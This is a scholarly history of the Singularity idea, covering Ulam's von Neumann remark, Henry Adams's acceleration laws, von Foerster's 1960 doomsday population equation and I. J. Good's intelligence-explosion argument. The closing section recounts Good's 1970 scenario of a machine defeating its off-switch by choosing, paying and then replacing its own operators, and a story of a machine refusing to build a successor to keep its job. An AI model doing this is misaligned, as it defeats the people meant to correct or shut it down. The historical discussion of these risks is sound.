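# The Singularity: from accelerating progress to the intelligence explosion

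## The 1958 remark and what it said

The Singularity is a supposed future event in which technology advances so fast, or machines become so much more intelligent than people, that human life changes past recognition. Most people now think of it as the result of artificial intelligence (AI), with machines that can do AI research building better machines, which build still better ones, until people can no longer steer or follow the process. Other writers use the word for any upheaval that fast technological change might produce. Writers also disagree about when or whether the event will happen.

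Accounts of the idea usually begin with John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Budapest-born mathematician who worked on set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory and early electronic computers, and served on the US Atomic Energy Commission in his last years. The source is one sentence by Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had known von Neumann for 25 years. Ulam wrote it after von Neumann's death, in a memorial article requested by the American Mathematical Society.

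### The sentence in its setting

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, placed the remark among recollections of his friend's character and talk. He had just explained that von Neumann knew how much mathematicians judge their work by taste, and feared that society might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quoted him as saying that the "interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease," and that quite different things may fill people's minds. Then, with no transition, Ulam described another conversation, which "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. These made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

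That is the whole passage. It has no quotation marks, although Ulam used them for the remark just before it. He did not say when or where the conversation took place, who else took part (presumably Ulam himself did), or which speaker thought of the comparison. The sentence contains nothing about computers, intelligence, or why technology accelerates. A few pages later Ulam described von Neumann's work on computing machines and his unfinished theory of automata, but he did not return to the singularity there.

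The wording also goes back to a hurried first draft. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton holds the typescript that Ulam mailed to its director, Robert Oppenheimer, on 30 December 1957, along with their correspondence (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958). Ulam apologised for having written the piece "in haste" to meet a deadline. Oppenheimer answered ten days later that he would not change a word. Ulam did change some, but the singularity sentence is the same in the typescript and in print. The words are therefore Ulam's, written from memory nearly eleven months after von Neumann's death. They may well be close to what von Neumann said, but nobody can check.

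Later writers turned the paraphrase into a quotation, mostly by leaving out the opening words about a conversation. Forbes printed the sentence, reworded slightly so that it could stand alone, as a statement by von Neumann in 1958. Smith pointed out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that von Neumann died in 1957 and that Ulam wrote the line. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, an explainer in a German computing trade paper, called it a famous quote and dated the conversation itself to 1958, after von Neumann's death. Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, in a version archived in 2014, credited von Neumann with coining the term and attributed Ulam's words to him, dating them to the mid-1950s. Scholars do it too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cited Ulam and hedged with "is said to have noted", but still presented the words as von Neumann's. In his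 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who did most to spread the term, correctly introduced the passage as Ulam paraphrasing von Neumann.

Quoting Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own invites people to treat each word as von Neumann's considered choice, and then to supply the theory behind it. The Substack essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, for example, describes the essence of his observation as a feedback loop in which more advanced technology lets people develop further technology faster. That idea is reasonable, and von Neumann may have held it, but it does not appear in Ulam's sentence.

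### What von Neumann published himself

*Can We Survive Technology?*, which von Neumann wrote in 1955, is a better source for his own view of accelerating technology. In it, he argued that technical progress was bringing on a crisis because the world in which it had to take place had become "both undersized and underorganized".

Von Neumann began with three things the industrial revolution had supplied at every stage: cheaper energy, easier control of human actions and reactions, and faster communication. Each made the other two more effective, and together they sped up large operations of every kind, from industry and trade to politics and migration. He thought people had mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times, habits and physiology fix most time scales. Firms, armies and states grew, and this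 growth absorbed the tensions that technology created as long as there was new territory to grow into and smaller political units to merge.

The earth's size sets a limit to that, and von Neumann believed the world had reached it or nearly so. He saw the first signs in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Aircraft and communications alone might have made Russia too small as well; nuclear weapons "merely" completed the development. An attack could now be decisive before the defender could devise a countermeasure. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

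He then described what he expected by 1980. Nuclear power would grow, and in a few decades energy might be as free as air. Automation would spread from calculation into industrial control and economic planning. Machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes already ran with only a few errors per day or week. The most striking case is climate control. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought people could also change climates on purpose, for instance by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on ice so that it absorbed more sunlight and melted. This would cost about as much as building the railways had. A country that altered the Arctic would also alter its neighbours' weather. All these technologies were useful but could do harm, and their effects crossed national borders.

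Computers are one item among several in this list, and von Neumann expected them to be used for control and planning. In a talk on defence in atomic war from about the same time, he estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown a thousandfold in a decade. In the essay he called the combined progress in control and communication "explosive". But he did not suggest that computers would design their successors or come to think better than people. The British mathematician I. J. Good made that argument in 1965.

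Von Neumann rejected bans on dangerous technologies. He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that stopping one line of work would eventually mean stopping them all, and that useful techniques lie too close to harmful ones to separate. Military secrecy, the closest thing to a test of such separation, worked for perhaps half a decade. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, by an authority so powerful and so good that if it existed, the international problem would already be solved. Abolishing war would be a better answer, but he doubted that revulsion at the last war would outlive the memory of it. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and new political forms that nobody could design in advance. He ended with some hope, because the species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". He thought it needed patience, flexibility and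 intelligence.

Ulam did not connect the conversation with this essay, and the two may be largely unrelated. Still, von Neumann left nothing closer to a commentary on the remark. The crisis the essay describes comes from acceleration meeting a fixed limit, the size of the planet, and does not involve anything becoming infinite.

### Poles and essential singularities

The phrase "essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics, and both men knew it. It comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of a complex number z = x + iy, where i is the square root of −1. Complex numbers fill a plane, so z can approach a point such as 0 from any direction. A singularity is a point where the function is not well behaved, and mathematicians classify isolated singularities by what the function does nearby.

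The function 1/z equals 10 at z = 0.1, 100 at z = 0.01, and 1,000 at z = 0.001. If z approaches 0 from the negative side or along the imaginary axis, the sign or angle of the result changes, but its size grows in the same way. This kind of singularity is called a pole. The function has no finite value at 0, but it behaves in an orderly way nearby, with its size going to infinity. Multiplying by z once removes the problem, since z × 1/z is 1.

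Now take e^(1/z), where e is about 2.718. From the positive side it explodes: z = 0.1 gives e^10, about 22,000, and z = 0.01 gives e^100, a number with 44 digits. From the negative side it dies away: z = −0.1 gives about 0.000045, and the values sink to zero. Along the imaginary axis, where z = iy, it equals cos(1/y) − i sin(1/y), which always has size 1 and circles the origin faster and faster as y shrinks. So the function has no limit at 0, not even infinity. This is an essential singularity. Written as a series,

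e^(1/z) = 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …

the function has infinitely many terms that blow up at 0, and multiplying by a power of z, however high, cannot remove them all. In any disc around 0, however small, the function takes every value except 0 itself infinitely often. The value 1, for instance, turns up at z = 1/(2πik) for every whole number k apart from 0, and these points crowd in on 0 as k grows.

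In history, a pole would be a date at which the speed of change becomes infinite. An essential singularity would be a date near which no trend settles down, so the course of events up to some moment would not show where they were heading. But the comparison is loose, because a date can only be approached along the line of time, not from all sides. A quantity that followed e^(1/t) would fall smoothly to zero as t approached 0 from the negative side. Ulam offered no function, but sin(1/t) would suit the idea better. It also has an essential singularity at 0, and as time approaches that date it swings between −1 and 1 ever faster without settling.

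### Infinite speed, lost foresight, or the end of a way of life

There is some evidence that Ulam meant the term in its technical sense. He was writing for mathematicians, in the *Bulletin* of their society, and they would all have recognised it. On the next page he used a second term from the same branch of mathematics, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known to a larger one. Where the extension exists, it is unique along a given path, and it cannot pass through a singularity. The two phrases fit together if von Neumann forecast by continuing the curve of history and the singularity was a point where the curve could not continue. The typescript at Princeton has "analytic prolongation" instead, so Ulam took some care to get at least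 this term right.

Other details point towards a looser use. Ulam wrote of "some" essential singularity, and only of the appearance of approaching it. In the next paragraph he recalled that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", often ironically. The phrase could be an example of that habit, and so partly a joke. "Essential" also has an everyday meaning. The technical meaning is possible, perhaps likely, but the passage cannot prove it.

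"Ever accelerating" means only that the speed keeps rising, so the remark gives little support to people who have taken it to mean that technological change will reach infinite speed. Fisher and Severini come close to that reading when they describe the mid-century idea as the point where exponential progress "approaches something resembling a vertical limit". Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so it can speed up forever without becoming infinite at any date. Reaching infinity on a particular date requires a steeper law, such as hyperbolic growth. If von Neumann or Ulam had meant a value going to infinity, they would have known that the right word was "pole" rather than "singularity".

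A loss of predictability is easier to defend, but most of the support comes from outside Ulam's sentence, which is about what can continue and doesn't mention foresight. This reading follows if "essential singularity" is meant technically, and it fits the picture of von Neumann as a man who extrapolated curves. It also agrees with his essay, where he wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, and that most first guesses about the political effects of new technology turn out wrong. But this is a familiar kind of uncertainty, and von Neumann still thought he could say a good deal about 1980.

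Read plainly, the words mean that a way of life would end. Human affairs "as we know them" could not go on, which leaves open whether other human affairs would replace them. This fits the remark about changing interests just before it, where von Neumann imagined people who no longer cared about science. (If they stopped caring, technical progress would presumably slow down, which is hard to reconcile with a speed going to infinity.) It also fits the essay, in which nation states of the existing size and the politics built on them could not last. The words could also refer to nuclear war, which would have stopped human affairs as he knew them. Ulam reported that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was almost immediate and extremely likely. The text does not settle whether he had transformation or destruction in mind, though either would end the existing order.

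### Henry Adams and the date of 1921

The idea that history was speeding up towards a break was half a century old by then. Its main earlier proponent was the American historian Henry Adams, who tried to give it numbers and a date. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, Adams (1904) measured progress by coal. He roughly estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which Adams found accurate enough.

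He acknowledged that he had no statistics from before about 1820. For earlier centuries he proposed doubling periods of 25 or 50 years, treating the choice as largely arbitrary, and then a "formula of squares", in which the force acting on one century is the square of the force on the century before. He admitted that he chose this formula because it was simple and that any other would do as well. He cared more that the acceleration was real and that, as a law of nature, it would not slow for human convenience. At the rate of progress since 1800, he wrote, every American alive in the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". He thought one more generation of acceleration would require "a new social mind". The human mind had always managed to react to new forces and might do so again, he wrote, "but it would need to jump".

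He was less sure where the jump would lead. His favourite image was the great comet of 1843, which fell almost straight into the sun, swung round it in a few hours and flew off unharmed. But he said society might also burn up like a meteor, recover its balance as matter does after an explosion, or reach its limit of growth like a plant. Critics of the Singularity still raise the last possibility, objecting that growth in nature levels off.

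Five years later Adams went further and computed a date, in an essay dated 1 January 1909 and titled "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". His brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry. Ice turns to water and water to steam at definite points, and he supposed that human thought changes form just as abruptly. To him, the clearest change was from religious to mechanical thinking around 1600, the age of Galileo and Bacon. He thought the mechanical phase had lasted until about 1900, when electricity and radium made the old mechanics obsolete.

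Under Adams's rule, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, so he gave the religious phase before it 300², or 90,000 years, which roughly matched what anthropologists then believed about the age of humanity. The electric phase would last the square root of 300, about 17 and a half years by his rounding, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of pure mathematical thought would follow and last the square root of that, about four years. This would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

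Adams allowed for an error in the starting point. If the mechanical phase ran for 400 years, until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half years, and the limit would come around 2025. That date has made him look prescient to some recent readers. Fisher and Severini, who rightly complain that histories of the Singularity overlook Adams, write that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. They have combined two separate calculations. Adams used that phrase for the intensity of thought in the twentieth century, which he calculated by squaring an arbitrary 6 three times. The year 2025 comes from his series of square roots, and only if the mechanical phase lasted 400 years. He also said that thought might subside at the limit into "an indefinitely long stationary period", as John Stuart Mill had predicted for the economy,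 instead of exploding.

Adams called himself an ignorant student of physics and asked the physicists to correct him. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, describes how his amateur excursions into science still disturbed readers, with reference to a related work of 1910 in which Adams argued that civilisation was running down along with the universe. Even without physics, the rule of 1909 is flawed because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. A historian who counted in months would therefore have ended the electric phase in 1905 and the ethereal phase before the summer of 1906, which would date the end of thought to three years before Adams wrote.

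The series does not lead to a final date by itself either. After four years, the next square roots are about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and they approach one year without falling below it. Since every phase lasts more than a year, the series can continue indefinitely into the future. Adams got an end date of 1921 because he stopped after the ethereal phase, reasoning that thought with only itself as a subject could go no further.

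## Growth curves that reach infinity and curves that do not

Adams's phases kept getting shorter, but they did not lead to a final date. Shrinking intervals lead to one only if they shrink fast enough. Intervals of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than two years. With intervals of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no end date. Progress is accelerating in both cases, and growth that will later level off can also be accelerating now, so anyone who shows that progress is accelerating still has to show which curve it follows.

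### Four kinds of curve

The curves differ in how their percentage growth rate changes over time. In exponential growth the rate stays the same, so the doubling time is fixed. At 2% a year, compounded continuously, a quantity doubles about every 35 years. The yearly increase rises only because the 2% applies to a larger quantity each year.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. It looks exponential at first, but the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling. The yearly increase rises until the quantity reaches half the ceiling, then shrinks.

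In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself grows exponentially. It might be 2% now, 4% in a century and 8% in two. Doubling times get shorter, but in the long run they shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the quantity is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to a power of the level reached. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity at a specific date, called a finite-time singularity.

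### Finding the date

One equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dN/dt = aN^(1+ε)

N is the quantity, t is time in years and a is a constant. Dividing dN/dt by N gives the growth rate, aN^ε. If ε (epsilon) is zero, the rate stays constant at a, and N grows exponentially. If ε is 1, the rate doubles whenever N doubles, and if ε is 0.1, each doubling of N raises the rate by about 7%. If ε is negative, the rate falls as N rises, so N still grows forever, but more slowly than an exponential.

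To find the date for a positive ε, collect the N terms on one side, as dN/N^(1+ε) = a dt, and integrate from a starting value N0 at time 0. This gives

N^(−ε) = N0^(−ε) − aεt

The left side gets smaller as N grows and would reach zero only if N were infinite. The right side falls in a straight line and does reach zero, at the time

t* = 1/(aεN0^ε)

Suppose N0 is 1 and growth starts at 2% a year, so that a = 0.02. With ε = 1, t* is 1/0.02, or 50 years. With ε = 0.1, it is 1/0.002, or 500 years, and with ε = 0.001 it is 50,000 years. Any ε above zero gives a finite t*, but at ε = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and there is no such date.

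The term aN0^ε is the initial growth rate, so the waiting time depends only on that rate and on ε. Changing the units of N does not change the date. The equation cannot be used to predict what happens after t*. With ε = 1 in the example, N equals 1/(1 − 0.02t), which is −50 in year 51. A finite-time singularity therefore means only that the equation must stop describing the quantity at some time before t*.

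The table compares five curves that all start at 1 and grow at about 2% a year to begin with.

| Curve | Year 49 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Year 400 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 52 | 749 | levels off |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 2,981 | always finite |
| Double exponential, rate doubling every century | 3.2 | 18 | 5,700 | 6 × 10^18 | always finite |
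| Hyperbolic, ε = 0.1 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 165 | 9.8 million | infinite in year 500 |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 1 | 50 | none | none | none | infinite in year 50 |

After 49 years, four of the five curves are still between 2.7 and 3.2, too close to tell apart with rough historical data. Steepness is also a poor guide to whether a curve reaches infinity. In year 400, the double exponential is hundreds of billions of times larger than the hyperbolic curve with ε = 0.1. The hyperbolic curve overtakes it only in the last month before year 500.

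### The population equation of 1960

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbola to history used world population. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He wrote *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) with two students, and *Science* published it on 4 November 1960. *Doomsday* starts from an ordinary population, whose growth rate per head, called its productivity, is its birth rate minus its death rate. In most species productivity falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If it falls in a straight line as numbers rise, the population follows the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

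They thought people might be an exception because people communicate. Communicating individuals can form coalitions, and these may grow until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition would be better at removing dangers and improving living conditions, so productivity would rise with numbers. Economists later gave the link between population and ideas a fuller theory, but in 1960 the support for it was thin. The authors pointed to the long build-up of society, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. They did not measure cooperation, and they proposed the form of the law "tentatively":

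productivity = a0N^(1/k)

Multiplying by N gives the equation above, with ε equal to 1/k. Its solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ (tau) is the number of years left until the singularity and K is a constant.

They then searched the literature for estimates of world population and discarded any that seemed to be copied from others. That left 24 estimates, from the time of Christ almost to 1958. A least-squares fit, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and a date of 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. Since ε is 1/0.990, or 1.01, the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the number of people.

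Von Foerster and his co-authors called the date a "singularity" once, in the mathematical sense, and otherwise "doomsday". The exact day was a joke. An error of five and a half years rules out that precision, and the decimal .87 covers roughly 12 to 16 November. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster was born on 13 November and supposedly picked his birthday.

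"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also tries to show that the curve was stable. It claims that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have calculated the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the same law had held for a thousand years, which is decent evidence that the fit was not an accident. Running the formula backwards worked less well. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, and astronomers then thought the universe was only about 24 billion years old. The paper treats this result with humor and explains that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

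Their equation 8 gives the doubling time. Since N = K/τ^k, the population doubles when τ shrinks to 2^(−1/k) of its present value, which takes (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ years. With k = 0.990, this comes to 0.503τ, so each doubling takes about half the time left. In 1960 that meant 34 years. Equation 13 in the printed paper has 0.445 instead of 0.503, which would mean 30 years. This is a slip, because the curve takes 33.7 years to double from 2.79 billion in 1960.

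The paper also gives the wrong value for the constant a0. It prints 5.5 × 10^−12, which is k divided by K, but equation 9 requires k divided by K^(1/k), or about 4.3 × 10^−12. Putting the printed value into the blow-up formula gives a doomsday in 2011. Neither mistake affects the paper's own date, which comes from a direct fit to the data.

The last part of the paper turns to policy, where optimists believed technology would keep feeding everyone and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and his students sided with the optimists, reasoning that technology had kept up for 100 generations and would do so for three more. They concluded, in their most famous lines, that people three generations on would not die of hunger but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. At 1960 lifespans, that meant halving the birth rate,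 to a little more than two children per family.

Von Foerster and his coauthors probably did not expect the population to become infinite. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe this would happen in 66 years, and was using the equation to draw attention to a weaker claim, that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble.

### Objections and replies

The curve annoyed demographers. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats one of their objections from a look back in *Science*, that the doubling time of a human population cannot fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. This is certainly true, since doubling in nine months would require every female on earth, of every age, to bear twins while nobody died. But on the 1960 curve the doubling time falls to nine months only in spring 2025, with about 120 billion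 people alive. The objection therefore proves that the curve must break before it reaches infinity, but not that it would break much earlier, and it does not affect von Foerster's weaker claim.

The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that the theory would not survive scrutiny. According to Sciencing, the authors replied that their equation was meant to show that fertility and mortality alone cannot explain human population growth, as they might for fruit flies, and advised Coale to find a physicist to explain the mathematics. The reply is witty but weak. Cooperation can change the size of a population only by changing births or deaths, as the paper's first equation shows, so a theory of coalitions needs to explain which of the two will change and how far it can change.

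SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that other letters called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In 1962 Harold F. Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was wrong, because the forecast did well for another three decades.

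Readers could not tell how seriously to take it, and von Foerster did not help them. MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never stepped out of his role. His archive shows that he worked on the effect. In an earlier plan, humanity was going to "choke" to death. He also mistook a joke for a serious letter. *Science* sent him a response that it planned to print, and he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned the truth at the last moment.

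Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the forecast from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually at face value. In 1963, a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it showed the need for pesticides to feed a growing population, although the paper had argued that food would not be the problem. In 1971, it was cited in a US Supreme Court abortion case as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to want more people.

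### How population left the curve

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' current population estimates, in billions. Growth is the yearly average since the date in the row above.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 6.8% | 1.2% |

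The forecast was very accurate for thirty years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it came closer than many demographers' projections. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. SciTechDaily says population began to fall behind in about 1993. The disagreement is small, since the UN's figures show population crossing the forecast curve in about 1994.

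The growth rate had stopped fitting the equation much earlier. The equation requires the rate to rise for as long as the population does, but *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a report on the Slovene news site 24ur, quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies human population, as dating the highest growth rate ever to the early 1960s. In Cohen's view, von Foerster's picture was right up to about that point and then stopped being right, which nobody could have known at the time. The total population still seemed to fit the formula for another thirty years because it had started above the curve and, for a while, grew faster than the formula required. Anyone who checked only the totals in 1985 would therefore have concluded that the mechanism was still working.

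Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food had driven population growth by keeping more children alive, while parents were not having more babies. Lower mortality can raise growth only so far, because a death rate cannot fall below zero. If 2% of a population dies each year, preventing every death adds only two percentage points to growth. The 1960 curve requires annual growth of 10% by the end of 2016 and 99% by November 2025. Births would have had to rise without limit for the population to follow that curve.

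Birth rates fell instead, because parents who could expect their children to survive had fewer. *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, lists this among five causes, along with family planning, longer education for women, better access to contraception and the move to cities, where children cost more to raise. Several of these are products of communication and cooperation. The *Science* paper may have been right that people who cooperate can change their own growth rate, but wrong about the direction. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut the paper had called for, and this happened without a central "peoplo-stat". The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too, but the UN expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

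On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, so UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) and Origo were wrong to describe the failed model as exponential. An exponential model would have predicted the population far more accurately. The formula's growth rate for 1960 was 1.48% a year, and a population growing at that constant rate from 3.0 billion in 1960 would have reached 8.1 billion by November 2026. The close match is partly luck, since actual growth first rose above 1.48% and later fell below it.

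The stated error of 5.5 years measures how far the date might move if the hyperbola is the right curve, and leaves out the chance that it is the wrong one. Even if the curve is a hyperbola, the date is less certain than it looks. *End of the world in 2026?*, on a Lithuanian physics site, lets readers adjust the curve by hand and finds that k = 1.17 with a doomsday in about 2100 also fits reasonably well. That comparison includes population figures from after 1960 and relies on judging the fit by eye, but it shows how far a modest change in k can shift the date.

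Two thousand years of data also contain less evidence than they seem to. On the fitted curve, population rose from about 95 million at the time of Christ to 2.8 billion in 1960, which is slightly less than five doublings. "Doomsday" treated its extrapolation as reaching only 4% beyond the last observation, because it measured the distance in calendar years. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation ran from about five to infinity. The data could show that ε had been close to 1 while the population was below three billion, but the predicted date also required ε to stay above zero at every larger population, for which there were no observations.

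## Machines that design better machines

Von Foerster's curve ran to infinity because he assumed that a larger population would be better at making itself grow. Human populations did not follow this pattern for long, but machines might. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, argued that machines able to design machines would set off an "explosion" of intelligence. He published the argument in 1959, 1962 and 1965, and later writers on the Singularity mostly quote the 1965 version.

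### Turing and von Neumann

In 1951, Turing warned that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, included this passage in a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Turing was considering how computers might learn, so his machines improved through education rather than by building successors. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year, that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

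Von Neumann came closer to the mechanism in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which lukeprog also quotes. He proposed that automata that build other automata have a "critical size". Below it, an automaton can build only things simpler than itself, so each generation is worse than the last. Above it, the process can become "explosive", with every automaton producing others that are more complex and capable. But he was talking about complexity in general and did not apply the idea to intelligence or the pace of history.

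Good used both "explosion" and "critical size" ten years later. He may have found the words elsewhere, since von Neumann's lectures did not appear in print until 1966 and anyone who followed atomic physics in the 1950s knew both terms.

### Good's first two versions

The argument first appears on the last page of a lecture that Good gave at IBM in December 1958 and published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. Good then supposed that someone would build a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would "clearly" follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. The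 result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

He expected the change to be sudden for a separate reason. A mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near the critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Such a threshold would make the change sudden even if people did all the designing. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

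In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explained how engineers might build the first machine that could design a better one. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had a human form for only the last million, so he concluded that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's would cost only a "small percentage" more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

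Good also took seriously the possibility that machines would reach a "ceiling" and remain fast and useful but uninspired. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as firms and countries can be too large. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he thought the best hope for explosive progress lay in specially bred men and women of genius, who might then find a way to remove it. An editor of the volume added that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection applies more widely, since a better researcher may still face problems that get harder faster than the researcher improves.

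### The argument of 1965

The famous version takes up three sentences near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper of more than fifty pages that is mostly about how brains and artificial neural networks might store meanings and recall them. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
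2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

This argument is simple but needs several more premises to be a proof, though James Barrat calls it "a simple and elegant proof" in a book extract published by Gizmodo.

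By definition, the machine would be a better designer than any one person. But thousands of specialists with laboratories and factories make computers, and a machine could surpass each of these people without matching all of them together. The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff later treated a machine equal to one person and a machine equal to the whole computer science community as separate milestones. Good had partly answered this problem in earlier papers, where he expected a great many such machines, linked so closely that they could act as one, so the cost of each copy is important.

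B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it was easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Although he gave no calculation, this estimate fits his view that reaching the intelligence of an ape would be most of the struggle. He considered a baby's first acquaintance with the world more remarkable than anything it learns afterwards.

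A machine that can design a better one must also actually do it. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better machine because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it had changed beyond recognition. This solves the problem only if the machine wants to improve or its owners can add the equipment themselves.

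Finally, the improvements must continue and must not become too small. Good's only support for this was the word "unquestionably". He had discussed a ceiling three years earlier but did not repeat that discussion here.

### Docility, survival and the missing acceleration

Good concluded that, because of the intelligence explosion it would start, the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how people could control it. Many quotations omit this proviso. Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, but Good left it out when he repeated the claim in the conclusions of his own paper.

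The proviso changes the claim a good deal, because people could stop inventing only if the machine were willing to explain how to control it, and such a machine would already have to be fairly well controlled. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good argued that people could not simply rely on the power switch, as Turing had suggested they could, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

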